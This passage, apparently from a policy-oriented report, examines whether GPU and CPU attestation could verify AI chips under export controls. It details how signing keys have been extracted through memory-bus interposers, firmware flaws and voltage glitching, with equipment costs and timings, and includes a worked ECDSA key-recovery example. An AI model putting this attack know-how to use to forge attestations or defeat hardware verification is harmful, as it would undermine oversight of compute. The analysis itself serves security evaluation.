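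If the report matches the reference files, a genuine GPU did not start with altered firmware or in an unapproved configuration, provided that the measuring code recorded the measurements accurately. The firmware Nvidia approved may still have a flaw. The verifier fetches reference files for the version numbers in the report, so an owner could install an old version with a known flaw and still match. To prevent this, the verifier can set a minimum version, or Nvidia can revoke the old reference file's certificate.

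### What the measurements cover

The word "driver" in these reference files is misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, a developer reports being surprised that the GPU still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified driver. The reply explains that the measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that Nvidia's attestation doesn't check the driver on the host directly. To check that driver, a verifier needs evidence from the CPU's attestation of the virtual machine.

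A GPU that nobody has tampered with can also fail attestation. On some Hopper GPUs, Nvidia repairs faulty memory by blowing fuses that permanently switch off the bad channels. The repair changes the measurements, and repaired GPUs failed attestation with several older driver versions. Nvidia fixed this in a newer driver. An export office that received such a failure would have to work out whether a repair or tampering caused it, and a dishonest owner could plausibly blame a repair, at least until the office insisted on the update.

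NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything a verification result can contain. The fields cover the outcomes of the verification checks, the GPU's model and unique identifier, and whether secure boot and debugging are enabled. No field gives the GPU's location, its owner or the work it has done.

### Who does the checking

The virtual machine can run these checks itself with Nvidia's local verifier, or send the evidence to Nvidia's remote attestation service (NRAS), which returns a signed verdict. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the remote service. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service, it runs in its own attested enclave, and Nvidia collects the GPU's unique identity and the requester's IP address.

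Local checking only partly removes the dependence on Nvidia, because the verifier still needs Nvidia's reference values and revocation answers. Intel's verification service also depends on Nvidia. It verifies a CPU's evidence but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, and it issues no result if Nvidia's service is down. Intel also offers local verification of the GPU's evidence, again with reference and revocation data from Nvidia. For sites cut off from the internet, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product that stores this data on the customer's premises, under an agreement with Nvidia. The stored revocation answers are only as current as the last update.

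With either method, the verifier still has to trust Nvidia's certificates, its handling of keys at the factory, the firmware it approves and its revocation answers. With the remote service, the verifier also has to trust Nvidia's verdict. The firmware is perhaps the hardest of these to check from outside. A matching hash shows that the GPU loaded the file Nvidia approved, but not what that file does. The developer on the forum also asked how to reproduce the reference measurements independently, and the reply offered no method.

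Revocation gives Nvidia considerable power over other people's machines. If a treaty relied on this service, Nvidia, or a government able to compel it, could make any GPU fail inspection without physical access to it.

The procedure serves a customer who wants to know whether a GPU is safe to use. After a good result, the customer switches the GPU to a ready state, which Gu and colleagues describe as the user's choice. An owner who has no interest in checking their own GPU can skip the procedure. An export office would have to demand reports from the owner and verify them itself.

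### Inside the closed system

Passing attestation helps a customer only if the GPU then protects the customer's work, so Gu and colleagues also looked for gaps in that protection. They began with the GPU's registers, the small storage cells a computer uses to monitor and control the GPU. Normally an administrator can read and change these freely, but confidential mode turns on a firewall that should hide most of them.

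To test it, the researchers read all 4,194,304 positions in the H100's register window with the mode off and then with it on. The share that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions. Nearly all the others returned zero, which doesn't reveal whether a register exists there. Most of the 1,042 exposed positions have no public description of what they do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any were dangerous. They called on Nvidia to explain why each one is needed. Their scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones an attacker could change.

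An attacker who controls the computer can watch and alter the connection between the CPU and the GPU. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it to protect different kinds of traffic. Data passes through a buffer in ordinary memory, so anything sensitive has to be encrypted or signed first. The researchers identified six paths.

| Path | What the researchers found |
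|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Encrypted contents, but readable and alterable queue information, which might let an attacker reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted contents, but the timing hints at the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory errors | Encrypted contents, with a visible pointer that shows when an error occurs (low risk) |
| Shared management of CPU and GPU memory | Some exposed queue information, though signed commands limit the damage |
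| Erasing GPU memory | Signed but readable commands, and completion signals that an attacker could alter |
| CUDA, the software layer through which programs use the GPU | Unknown, because the relevant code is closed |

The gap in the last row is large, since model weights and the programs that process them travel this way. The researchers could see which keys CUDA fetched but not exactly how it used them, and they call their account of this path speculation.

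None of these weaknesses exposes the attestation key, so they don't help anyone forge a report. But they make it less certain that a GPU which started with approved firmware carried out exactly the commands it received. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia's security team before publication and recommended encrypting the queue information as well.

### What the threat model leaves out

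In Nvidia's threat model, an attacker may control the computer's operating system and startup firmware, tamper with traffic to the GPU, try to replace the GPU's firmware, or unplug the GPU.

It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the wiring inside or the memory chips beside the processor. Gu and colleagues argue that modern packages are so dense that such an attack is difficult and has a high chance of destroying the chip. That risk may well deter a thief with access to one GPU in somebody else's data centre, but it is much less of a deterrent to an owner with GPUs to spare.

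The H100's data protection also depends more on the chip's packaging than readers might expect from the term "confidential computing". *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 doesn't encrypt the data in its main memory. A firewall blocks access through the GPU's normal connections, but protection against a physical probe relies on the packaging.

Denial of service is also out of scope. Whoever controls the computer can always stop a GPU from responding. A cloud customer whose GPU stops responding can switch providers, but an export office would not know whether the GPU was broken, switched off or sold.

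### Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, keeps the basic procedure. Intel's sample result for two Blackwell GPUs shows the same checks on certificates, revocation, nonce, signature and measurements. The main changes concern groups of GPUs and the links between them.

Large models need several GPUs working together over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between them. Hopper can give a confidential virtual machine a group of GPUs, but it leaves the NVLink traffic unencrypted to preserve speed. Blackwell can encrypt that traffic. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the resulting slowdown on a server with eight B200s. Well-configured systems for running models lost about 1–3% of their speed, and training across eight GPUs lost 10–13%, all of it from encrypted communication between GPUs. The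 paper assumes the security works and doesn't test it. Its figures matter to anyone who wants to require attestation, because an owner who has to leave confidential mode on loses this speed continuously.

Sources conflict on whether Blackwell also encrypts its main memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that it does, but no Blackwell GPU was available in confidential mode for its tests. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe the memory as firewalled but not encrypted. They found that matrix multiplication on a B300, a later Blackwell model, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode. This is consistent with unencrypted memory but doesn't prove it, since fast enough encryption hardware might give the same result. Their evidence is the better of the two so far, and if they are right, the packaging matters as much on the B300 as on the H100.

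Yin and Wang also found a new gap on their B300 server, where several customers, each with a separate group of one, two, four or eight GPUs, can share one set of NVLink switches. The server's operator runs the software that sets up the groups. A customer can verify the GPUs but can't get attested evidence of which version of that software is running or how it has programmed the switches. Someone counting chips can therefore verify each GPU's identity but has to trust the operator about how the group is wired.

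Vera Rubin pairs Nvidia's next GPU, Rubin, with a new CPU called Vera. In May, Red Hat (2026), which sells software for confidential computing, listed Hopper and Blackwell as the generations that confidential computing secures "today" and Rubin as a future one. That doesn't show whether Rubin closes the gap around the switches or changes how the GPU holds its key.

### Google and AMD

Google builds its TPUs for its own data centres and controls the machines around them. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (Rajwade, 2026), a trade-magazine article by a Google engineer, describes Google's Titan chip as the root of trust for the whole server in systems built around the TPU v5p. A signature from Titan therefore identifies the machine rather than the individual TPUs in it, as with other external roots of trust.

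AMD's best-known attestation technology, SEV-SNP, is a feature of its CPUs. Gu and colleagues ran their H100 experiments on a server with AMD CPUs, where SEV-SNP protected the virtual machine and Nvidia's own keys identified the GPU. An AMD accelerator in the same server would also need its own device key and certificate. AMD's role in Caliptra doesn't establish that any AMD accelerator on sale has them.

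## Extracting the signing key

Anyone with a copy of a chip's signing key can produce reports that pass every check described so far. When the chip signs with its key, it reads memory, takes time and draws power. An attacker who observes these effects closely enough may be able to work out the key without breaking the underlying cryptography.

### Memory encryption that repeats itself

A server's processor keeps most of its working data in memory modules, small circuit boards that plug into slots beside it. Someone who opens the case can tap the wires between the processor and the modules, so processors with TEEs encrypt data before sending it to memory. Intel places the encryption circuit on the path to the memory (Intel, 2026). The processor generates the key internally, and software can't read it.

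Intel uses a standard method called AES-XTS. The ciphertext C depends on the key K, the memory address a and the data P:

C = E(K, a, P)

Nothing else enters the calculation, so if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the wires twice. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for lower-overhead memory protection, identifies this as a possible leak. The same data encrypts differently at different addresses, so an observer has to follow one address over time to spot a repeat. The right-hand column of this made-up example shows a method that also mixes in a counter, which changes with every write.

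| Moment | Data at the address | Ciphertext with AES-XTS | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Q7 | Q7 |
| 2 | 8 | M2 | T9 |
| 3 | 5 | Q7 | B4 |

With AES-XTS, the observer can tell that the address held the same value at moments 1 and 3. If they know the program stored a 5 at moment 1, they know it also stored a 5 at moment 3. With enough known values, they can build a dictionary that maps ciphertexts to data without learning K. This works only for data that takes few possible values, since a random 256-bit key would match nothing in the dictionary.

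Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did use a changing value, in the form of a counter. But counters take up space and add memory traffic, and that version could protect only 512 MB. *TEE.fail* explains that Intel gave up the counters on servers to encrypt as much as 1 TB.

Some Intel processors can also store a short check code with each block of data to detect alterations. The code doesn't protect against passive eavesdropping. An old block returned with its old code should also still pass the check, because none of the code's listed inputs changes from one write to the next.

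### How one signature can reveal the key

Intel's processors sign attestations with ECDSA, one of the elliptic-curve methods in the NIST standard. The signer has a long-term private key d and picks a fresh secret number k for each signature. From k it computes a point on the curve, and from that point a number r. Write z for the hash of the message and n for a large public prime. The second half of the signature is

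s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

Here "mod n" means keeping the remainder after division by n, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives remainder 1 when multiplied by k. Anyone who sees the message and the signature knows r, s, z and n. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d, and every possible k goes with a different d. An attacker who learns k can rearrange the equation:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod n

Suppose n is 101, the private key d is 37, the hash z is 20, k is 9 and r is 5. (In a real signature, r is computed from k.) Then z + r·d is 205, which leaves 3 when divided by 101. The inverse of 9 is 45, because 9 × 45 = 405 leaves 1, so s is the remainder of 45 × 3, which is 34. An eavesdropper who learns k computes s·k = 34 × 9 = 306, which leaves 3. Subtracting the hash, 20, gives −17, or 84 after adding 101. The inverse of r is 81, and 84 × 81 = 6804 leaves 37, the private key.

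The attacker therefore needs k from only one signature. Signing software typically processes k a few bits at a time, fetching one of a small set of precomputed points for each group. If a group has four bits, there are sixteen possible points. The fetched point crosses the memory wires encrypted, but an observer with a dictionary can tell which of the sixteen it was, and so learns four bits of k. Sixty-four such matches would give all 256 bits. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key this way from a single signing operation.

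Programmers have long known that k is sensitive, so they write "constant-time" signing code, which takes the same time whatever k is. This keeps timing from revealing k, but it doesn't help when the leak comes from repeated contents. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from the constant-time code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library.

### WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM

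Three attacks published in 2025 use an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap and then TEE.fail, which extends the attack to newer memory and appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. A team that included researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium built Battering RAM.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail | Battering RAM |
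|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR5 (newer) | DDR4 |
| Targets | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the interposer does | Copies the traffic | Copies the traffic | Redirects reads and writes |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 | Under €50 |

WireTap and TEE.fail require the attacker to open the server and control its operating system. The machine's owner can already do both, whereas a thief in somebody else's data centre would struggle to.

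The low cost surprised people because earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues trace that figure to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) and call it vastly overestimated. They built their own setup from second-hand equipment and say that hobbyists could do the same. The 2019 attack also yielded less, since it revealed which addresses a program used but not what it stored there.

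The attacks are also fairly quick. SecurityWeek reported that WireTap extracted a key within 45 minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts TEE.fail at about 15 minutes, but Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a news report that calls it a "three-minute attack". The shorter figure may cover only part of the attack. Either would be short enough to fit between two inspections.

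TEE.fail extracted Intel's provisioning certification key, which has roughly the same role as the device key on an Nvidia GPU. Intel certifies this key, which in turn certifies the attestation key that signs the processor's reports. Anyone with the provisioning certification key can create and certify attestation keys on any computer, then use them to sign any SGX or TDX report. The researchers took the key from a machine that Intel's system rated UpToDate, its highest trust status. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, they then forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification with the same status. UpToDate means that a machine has the current security updates, but no update reveals whether someone has been monitoring its memory traffic.

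On AMD's processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted only a key belonging to a program inside a confidential virtual machine. This is bad for that program's users but doesn't let anyone forge AMD attestations. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that AMD signs attestations in a separate security processor, whereas Intel's SGX and TDX hold the signing key in main memory.

None of the stolen keys came from a GPU. The researchers ran work on unprotected hardware and still passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a genuine GPU in another computer. They did not extract the device key from that GPU's fuses.

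Moving Intel's signing code somewhere safer would help only partly. Secret Network, a blockchain service that runs private contracts in SGX, gives every participating machine the same master key. Chuang and colleagues took one machine's private key from the Secret Network program's memory and used it to get the master key, without needing Intel's key. A treaty system that kept its records in a TEE on the owner's premises would have the same weakness.

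Battering RAM tampers with memory accesses instead of observing them. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory cells, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor treats as harmless. Deterministic encryption helps the attacker here too, because old ciphertext still decrypts correctly when put back at its original address. Intel's firmware checks for overlapping addresses at startup, but Battering RAM creates the overlap while the machine is running. According to KU Leuven, the device also bypasses the software fixes that Intel and AMD issued for BadRAM, the team's 2024 attack on the same principle.

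### Keys stolen by software

Some attacks don't require an interposer or even opening the case. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) showed that someone with administrator control over a server can extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP.

AMD had designed its keys to survive a leak from old firmware. The security processor starts with a root seed in its fuses and hashes it repeatedly. Firmware version v receives the result after 255 − v hashes:

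seed(v) = H(H(…H(root seed)…)), with H applied 255 − v times

Version 8 gets the result after 247 hashes and version 7 after 248. Anyone with the seed for version 8 can hash it once more to get the seed for version 7, but nobody can reverse the hash to go from 7 to 8. Stealing the key of an outdated version therefore doesn't help an attacker pose as an updated machine. (The real design repeats this for several layers of firmware.)

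This protection fails if the root seed leaks, because the attacker can then compute the seed for every firmware version. Shen and Qin recovered the root seed by combining two flaws. An old weakness in the processor's read-only code let them run their own program on the security processor. The hardware blocked that program from reading the fuses that store the seed but let it alter them, which was enough to recover the seed. They could then forge valid reports for any firmware version.

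AMD replied that no action was needed because the attack depends on a weakness it had already disclosed. This answer is weak when the owner is the adversary, because the read-only code can't change after manufacture and the owner can reinstall vulnerable old firmware at any time. Shen and Qin suggest using hardware to block changes to the fuses and enforcing the fuses' error checks, which AMD had designed but left switched off. Both remedies look more useful for future processors than for those already sold. A verifier might have to stop accepting Milan processors from owners it distrusts, even if their reports list recent firmware.

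Intel has had comparable problems. *ÆPIC Leak* found that certain registers in some Intel processors let anyone with administrator rights read leftover data from other programs, including programs inside SGX. SC Media reported that the security firm Positive Technologies had extracted two root keys from Intel processors, including the one used for attestation. Intel had a stronger reply than AMD because, according to Heise's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, the extraction involved a cheap, discontinued Celeron processor, physical access and flaws for which patches had been available since 2017.

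Deterministic encryption can also leak information to software. Wilke's dissertation on current TEEs showed that software controlling an AMD server could watch a virtual machine's ciphertext for repeats. Intel's processors blocked software from reading the ciphertext, and AMD later added a feature that hides it. TEE.fail defeats this feature by reading the ciphertext from the wires instead of through software.

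Once someone has written a working software attack, an owner with ten thousand affected chips can run it on all of them. But the manufacturer can fix many software flaws with an update, which it can't do for an exposed wire.

The manufacturer's own records might be another source of keys. Sakurai states that the makers of TEEs know either the attestation key or the secret behind it. The Ritual engineer argues in the essay that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep this material and that a government could compel them to hand it over, but labels this as speculation. If it's right, the American government could forge attestation reports from these processors without physical access to them.

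### Timing, power and probes

A chip can also leak a key through the physical side effects of computing. TPM-Fail, a 2020 attack on security chips that sign attestations for whole computers, used small differences in signing time. Each signature's timing revealed a little about the size of k, and an attacker could combine timings from many signatures to solve for the signing key d. Sakurai notes that the attack needed no physical access.

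Power analysis similarly exploits the fact that a circuit draws slightly more current when more of its bits change, so its power consumption depends a little on the numbers it handles. The attacker records many operations, guesses a small part of the secret, and predicts how the power would have varied if the guess were right. The correct guess produces the predictions that best fit the recordings. An antenna near the chip can pick up the same variation as electromagnetic radiation, often from just one region of the circuit. The attacker may not even need measuring equipment. Shen and Qin cite work that extracted secrets using the power readings that AMD's processors make available to software.

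Chip designers respond by mixing random numbers into each step, so that the chip's power use no longer depends on the secret. They can also limit how often the chip uses a key. On an Nvidia GPU, the attestation key signs every report, and an owner can request reports repeatedly. The device key signs only when the GPU starts, so an owner would have to restart the GPU many times to collect many power recordings, which would slow the attack but not prevent it.

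In a probing attack, the attacker opens the chip's package and reads the stored secret directly, either by viewing the fuses under a microscope or by placing fine needles on the wires that carry the key. This takes a laboratory and specialist staff, and it often ruins the chip. Every chip of a given model has the same layout, so what the attacker learns by destroying the first few applies to the rest. But each chip has its own secret, so the attacker has to repeat the final reading on every chip whose key they want. Probing is therefore likely to suit a state that wants a few identities better than a smuggler who wants thousands.

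### What this means for AI accelerators

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a case of extracting the device key or attestation key from an Nvidia data-centre GPU or a Google TPU. Shen and Qin's attack targets a CPU. They list two other attacks on AMD's confidential virtual machines, Fabricked and StackWarp, both from 2026, which also target CPUs.

TEE.fail's method doesn't carry over directly to the H100, because the GPU's main memory sits inside the same package as the processor, leaving no slot for an interposer. The GPU also signs its reports on an internal security or management processor. It is not public whether the key, or the k used in a signature, ever passes through the GPU's main memory. If either did, the attacker would have to get a probe inside the package but wouldn't need a dictionary, because the H100 doesn't encrypt that memory.

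The Milan case may be the closer parallel. Nvidia's GPUs, like Milan, have a fused secret, a security processor with read-only code, and a closed design that outsiders have to reverse-engineer. This doesn't show that they share Milan's flaws, but AMD had also locked its fuses against reading, and the gap was in a function that few people would have thought to check.

The lack of published attacks is weak evidence that GPU keys are safe. Nvidia has offered GPU attestation only since Hopper, and academics can get an ordinary server more easily than several H100s that they might destroy in testing. The estimated cost of tapping server memory was $170,000 until researchers looked for a cheaper way and brought it down. An export office estimating the cost of copying a GPU's key should probably treat it as unknown and use a very wide range, at least until a laboratory has seriously tried to copy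 one and published how long it took.

### Intel and AMD call physical attacks out of scope

In its response to the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in its own response, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

The exclusion is reasonable for cloud customers, because armed guards and biometric locks keep strangers from entering Google's data centres and unplugging memory.

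Chuang and colleagues answer that many customers use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks admitted any machine in the world that could present a valid attestation. BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month, relied on TDX to stop its operators from cheating. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could read BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected.

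Users may also have misunderstood what they were buying. Wombatech's *new physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that more than a dozen organisations had given confusing, misleading or false public assurances about TEEs. A security veteran quoted in the article was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". Some companies had added their own protections. Meta said that its system for WhatsApp would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, though it did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD processors.

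An export office is worse off than any of these customers, because the attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their security claims are the ones a chip's owner is best placed to carry out. Nvidia also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, so the office can't cite a manufacturer's claims as evidence that the owner hasn't copied a key.

### Recovering from a leak

Manufacturers often repair processors by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor runs programs. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel ruled out a microcode fix for the memory encryption. The encryption engine is a fixed circuit, and microcode can't add the circuitry and storage that a counter for every block of memory would need, so the weakness will last as long as the processors do. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware, since Intel discontinued the version of SGX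 with changing ciphertexts partly because it was slow.

Intel's *attestation services* include public revocation lists, but as with Nvidia's GPUs, revocation helps only after somebody notices the theft. A theft may go unnoticed because listening to memory doesn't damage the machine. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a thread on Intel's forum, Elod raised the possibility that a previous owner of a second-hand processor might have copied its keys years before. Elod asked which recovery procedures Intel supports and whether they could be combined with a physical audit and a locked enclosure. Nobody had replied by November 2025.

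According to the Ritual engineer's essay, a factory reset of SGX gives an Intel server a new identity, and endorsements of the old one no longer apply to the machine. A buyer could reset a second-hand server on arrival and register only the new identity. The reset doesn't cancel a key that was already stolen, so verifiers must also stop accepting the old identity. Resetting doesn't help against the current owner, who can extract the new key.

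A secret in fuses is harder to replace. AMD's root seed and the device key in an Nvidia GPU are both permanent. If a flaw exposed the device keys of a whole GPU generation, an export office could have to choose between accepting reports it can't trust and writing off every chip of that type. Caliptra's spare fuses partly address this problem, since they can store a new secret number after delivery.

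Many operators have turned to lists of approved processors. In Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, an organisation reads the permanent identifier of each processor in its own building and signs a certificate for it. A verifier later checks the ordinary attestation and compares its identifier with the one in the organisation's certificate, which adds about five milliseconds. Intel has proposed a similar scheme called *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, and Benny_Intel's announcement of the same name introduced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers.

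Such a list stops an attacker who extracts a key from a processor that isn't on it. Intel's certificate ties the key to that processor's identifier, so even a perfectly forged report fails. But the list offers no protection if someone copies the key of an approved processor. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's machines and makes the organisation responsible for guarding them. A cloud company can sign its own list because its customers have already decided to trust it. For export controls, somebody other than the processors' owner would have to compile the list, and would need a reason to believe that nobody had extracted the keys before or after it was compiled.

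A verifier can also watch for the same key being used in two places. If one chip identity answers from two data centres at once, or reports two different firmware versions within a minute, someone has probably copied its key. The verifier could make copies easier to spot by giving the chip a new random number at each check and asking for it back at the next. Suppose a thief's laptop and the genuine chip both hold the key and the number 3. The laptop answers first and receives the number 8. When the genuine chip next answers, it returns 3 instead of 8, so the verifier detects the conflict.

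This would catch a thief who works against the owner, but a dishonest owner could evade it by copying the number from one machine to the other. The owner could also sell the chip and answer every challenge from the laptop, so the verifier would hear from only one machine.

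## Making the root of trust accept unapproved code

An owner who can't read a chip's secrets from outside may still be able to run a program on the part of the chip that handles them. Secure boot is supposed to prevent this by running only firmware the manufacturer has signed. One way around it is fault injection, which means physically disturbing the chip at a chosen moment so that it computes wrongly or skips a check.

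### How a disturbance skips a check

A processor works in steps timed by its clock. During each step, signals pass through a group of circuits, and storage cells record the results at the end. If the supply voltage dips, the signals slow down, and a cell may record a value before the right one arrives. A clock pulse that comes too early has the same effect, according to *SoK*, a survey of the field by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025). An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil disturbs the voltage in one region of the chip. A laser can flip single bits, but the attacker must first expose the silicon.

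The wrong value might be part of an instruction. Suppose the startup code compares two hashes, jumps to a "stop" routine if they differ, and otherwise starts the firmware. If a fault turns the jump into an instruction that does nothing, the processor starts the firmware even if the hashes differ.

Liu and colleagues collected prices and one reported success rate for each method. The rates come from experiments on different chips, so they give only a rough idea of how the methods compare.

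| Method | Cost of equipment | Reported success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock | $50 to $600 | 1.4% |
| Electromagnetic pulse | $4,000 to over $10,000 | About 2% |
| Laser | $500 to over $50,000 | Nearly 100% |

Laser fault injection equipment has only recently become this cheap. In *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection*, the Finnish security firm Fraktal says that its published design costs under $500 to build and that such equipment used to cost hundreds of thousands of euros.

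The signature check at startup is a natural target because it ends in a single yes-or-no decision, so making the chip execute one instruction incorrectly may be enough to get unapproved code accepted. The check also happens soon after the power comes on, at nearly the same moment each time, and an attacker who misses can restart the chip and try again.

If the check fails to stop unapproved code, that code may run with access to the secrets used to sign the chip's reports. It can then copy the secrets off the chip, or stay on the chip and sign false reports. DICE limits the damage, because unapproved code should receive a different secret and a certificate containing that code's hash. But this works only if the chip hashes the same code it then runs and blocks access to the device secret before running it, and a fault could disrupt either step.

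### AMD's secure processor

A security processor signs an AMD server's attestations. When the server starts, read-only code in that processor loads a public key from a memory chip on the motherboard and compares the key's hash with a stored value. The code then uses the key to check the next piece of firmware.

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) replaced the public key with their own and signed their firmware with the matching private key. They then briefly lowered the security processor's voltage during the hash comparison. When the fault worked, the processor accepted their key and ran their firmware.

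The attacker has to open the server, attach wires to the motherboard and rewrite the memory chip, but does not have to open the processor's package. The equipment cost about $42. The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, which were all the generations of AMD server processor that supported confidential virtual machines at the time. Once the researchers had found good settings, 0.13% to 0.20% of attempts succeeded. Each attempt took about three seconds, and the average wait for a success ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. Finding the settings took longer, though the first success on each processor came within six hours.

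The firmware then copied out the secrets from which the processor derives its signing keys. On Zen 3 (Milan), AMD had tried to limit such leaks with the chain of hashes described in the previous section, which gives each firmware version its own seed. But the processor reads the version number from the firmware file. Once it had accepted the researchers' key, they could set that number to anything, and they chose 255, the highest possible. The processor therefore output values from the top of the chain, and the researchers could hash these repeatedly to derive the key for every possible version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

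Requiring the latest firmware does not prevent this attack, because the attacker can sign attestations as if they came from a processor running that version. The attacker can also carry out the attack on a processor bought for the purpose, then use its keys to deceive customers whose virtual machines run on other processors.

Buhren and Krachenfels recommend deriving the keys from a hash of the firmware, as DICE does, instead of from a version number. Any secrets the attacker's firmware received would then be useless for imitating AMD's firmware. However, even a harmless update would change the keys, and the processor could no longer produce keys for older versions, as it can in AMD's design.

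### How long an attack takes

Low success rates protect a chip only if attempts are slow or scarce. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of 1 in 1,000 and the attacker makes one attempt a second. The average number of attempts needed is 1/p, or 1,000, which takes about 17 minutes. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This reaches 95% after about 2,995 attempts, or 50 minutes. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones may not be. On AMD's processors, successes were unevenly spread over time, so the researchers warn against using their rates to calculate a worst case.

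A manufacturer could make the chip wait after every failed start:

| Time per attempt | Average time to success | Time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 2.8 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 2 days |
| 10 minutes | 7 days | 3 weeks |

These waits would hinder an intruder in somebody else's data centre much more than an owner who has the chip for years. A wait that doubles after each failure is a much stronger defence. If the first wait is one second, the waits after 25 failures would add up to more than a year, and the attacker would have a 2.5% chance of success in that time.

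A limit on failed starts makes chips, rather than time, the attacker's main constraint. If a chip shuts down permanently after ten failures, an attacker has about a 1% chance of success with each chip and ruins about 99 for every success. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, one key would cost about $3 million. A smuggler could hardly profit at that price, but a government that wanted a few identities might pay it.

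The limit would make the preparation even more expensive. Buhren and Krachenfels report 486,695 attempts on their Zen 3 processor, which would have used up nearly 49,000 processors at ten attempts per chip. An attacker would therefore look for a way around the limit, such as a test version of the chip that doesn't enforce it.

The limit is also awkward to build. A fault often crashes the chip before it can record a failure, so the chip would have to record each start before checking the signature and clear the record afterwards. The owner must not be able to reset the count, and a fault might disrupt the counting too. Power cuts and bad updates also cause failed starts, so a strict limit would destroy some honest owners' chips.

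### Testing the defences in public

Raspberry Pi released a microcontroller called the RP2350 in August 2024. It has sensors that halt the chip when they detect a voltage glitch, a coprocessor that repeats important checks, and random delays that make glitches harder to time. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from a locked chip. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. In *Security through transparency*, Raspberry Pi announced four valid entries, and it paid $20,000 for each. All four attacks needed physical access to the chip. Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found another attack.

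Four of the five attacks used faults. (The other, by the security firm IOActive, used an ion beam to read the memory cells directly, though it could not yet fully separate neighbouring bits.)

| Disturbance | Effect | Why the defences missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of power to the settings memory | The chip read a test pattern in place of its security settings and reopened its debugging connection | The test pattern was itself a valid, unsafe setting |
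| Dip in the main voltage | The chip skipped an instruction during a restart and ran unsigned code | The sensors suited a faster clock than the one then running |
| Laser pulse | The chip hashed approved firmware but ran other code | A laser doesn't trigger the voltage sensors |
| Two electromagnetic pulses | The chip left secret memory unlocked | The pulses were too localised for the sensors |

The laser attack matters most for attestation. If a fault can make a chip hash one program and run another, a similar fault might defeat the measurement that DICE relies on. The RP2350 attack doesn't prove this, because it targeted a signature check, but a chip that uses the same hash for the signature check and the DICE measurement would be an obvious candidate for such an attack.

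The sensors caught many voltage glitches, but Hextree found that even at their highest sensitivity they missed enough to make an attack feasible. The explanation about the clock comes from *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a presentation by the people who found the attacks. Buhren and Krachenfels think sensors are promising but expect some glitches to have shapes that a given sensor can't detect. They also considered putting the voltage regulator inside the processor, but point out that an attacker could switch to electromagnetic pulses.

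Repeating a check should help more, because the attacker then needs two faults. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, both would succeed about once in a million attempts, or every 11.6 days on average at one attempt a second. But designers have to protect every instruction that matters. On the RP2350, the code that received a restart command was protected against faults, but a later function assumed the command was safe. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes a similar gap in another security chip. Its signing code makes an important comparison twice, but the signature check in its startup code makes that comparison only once.

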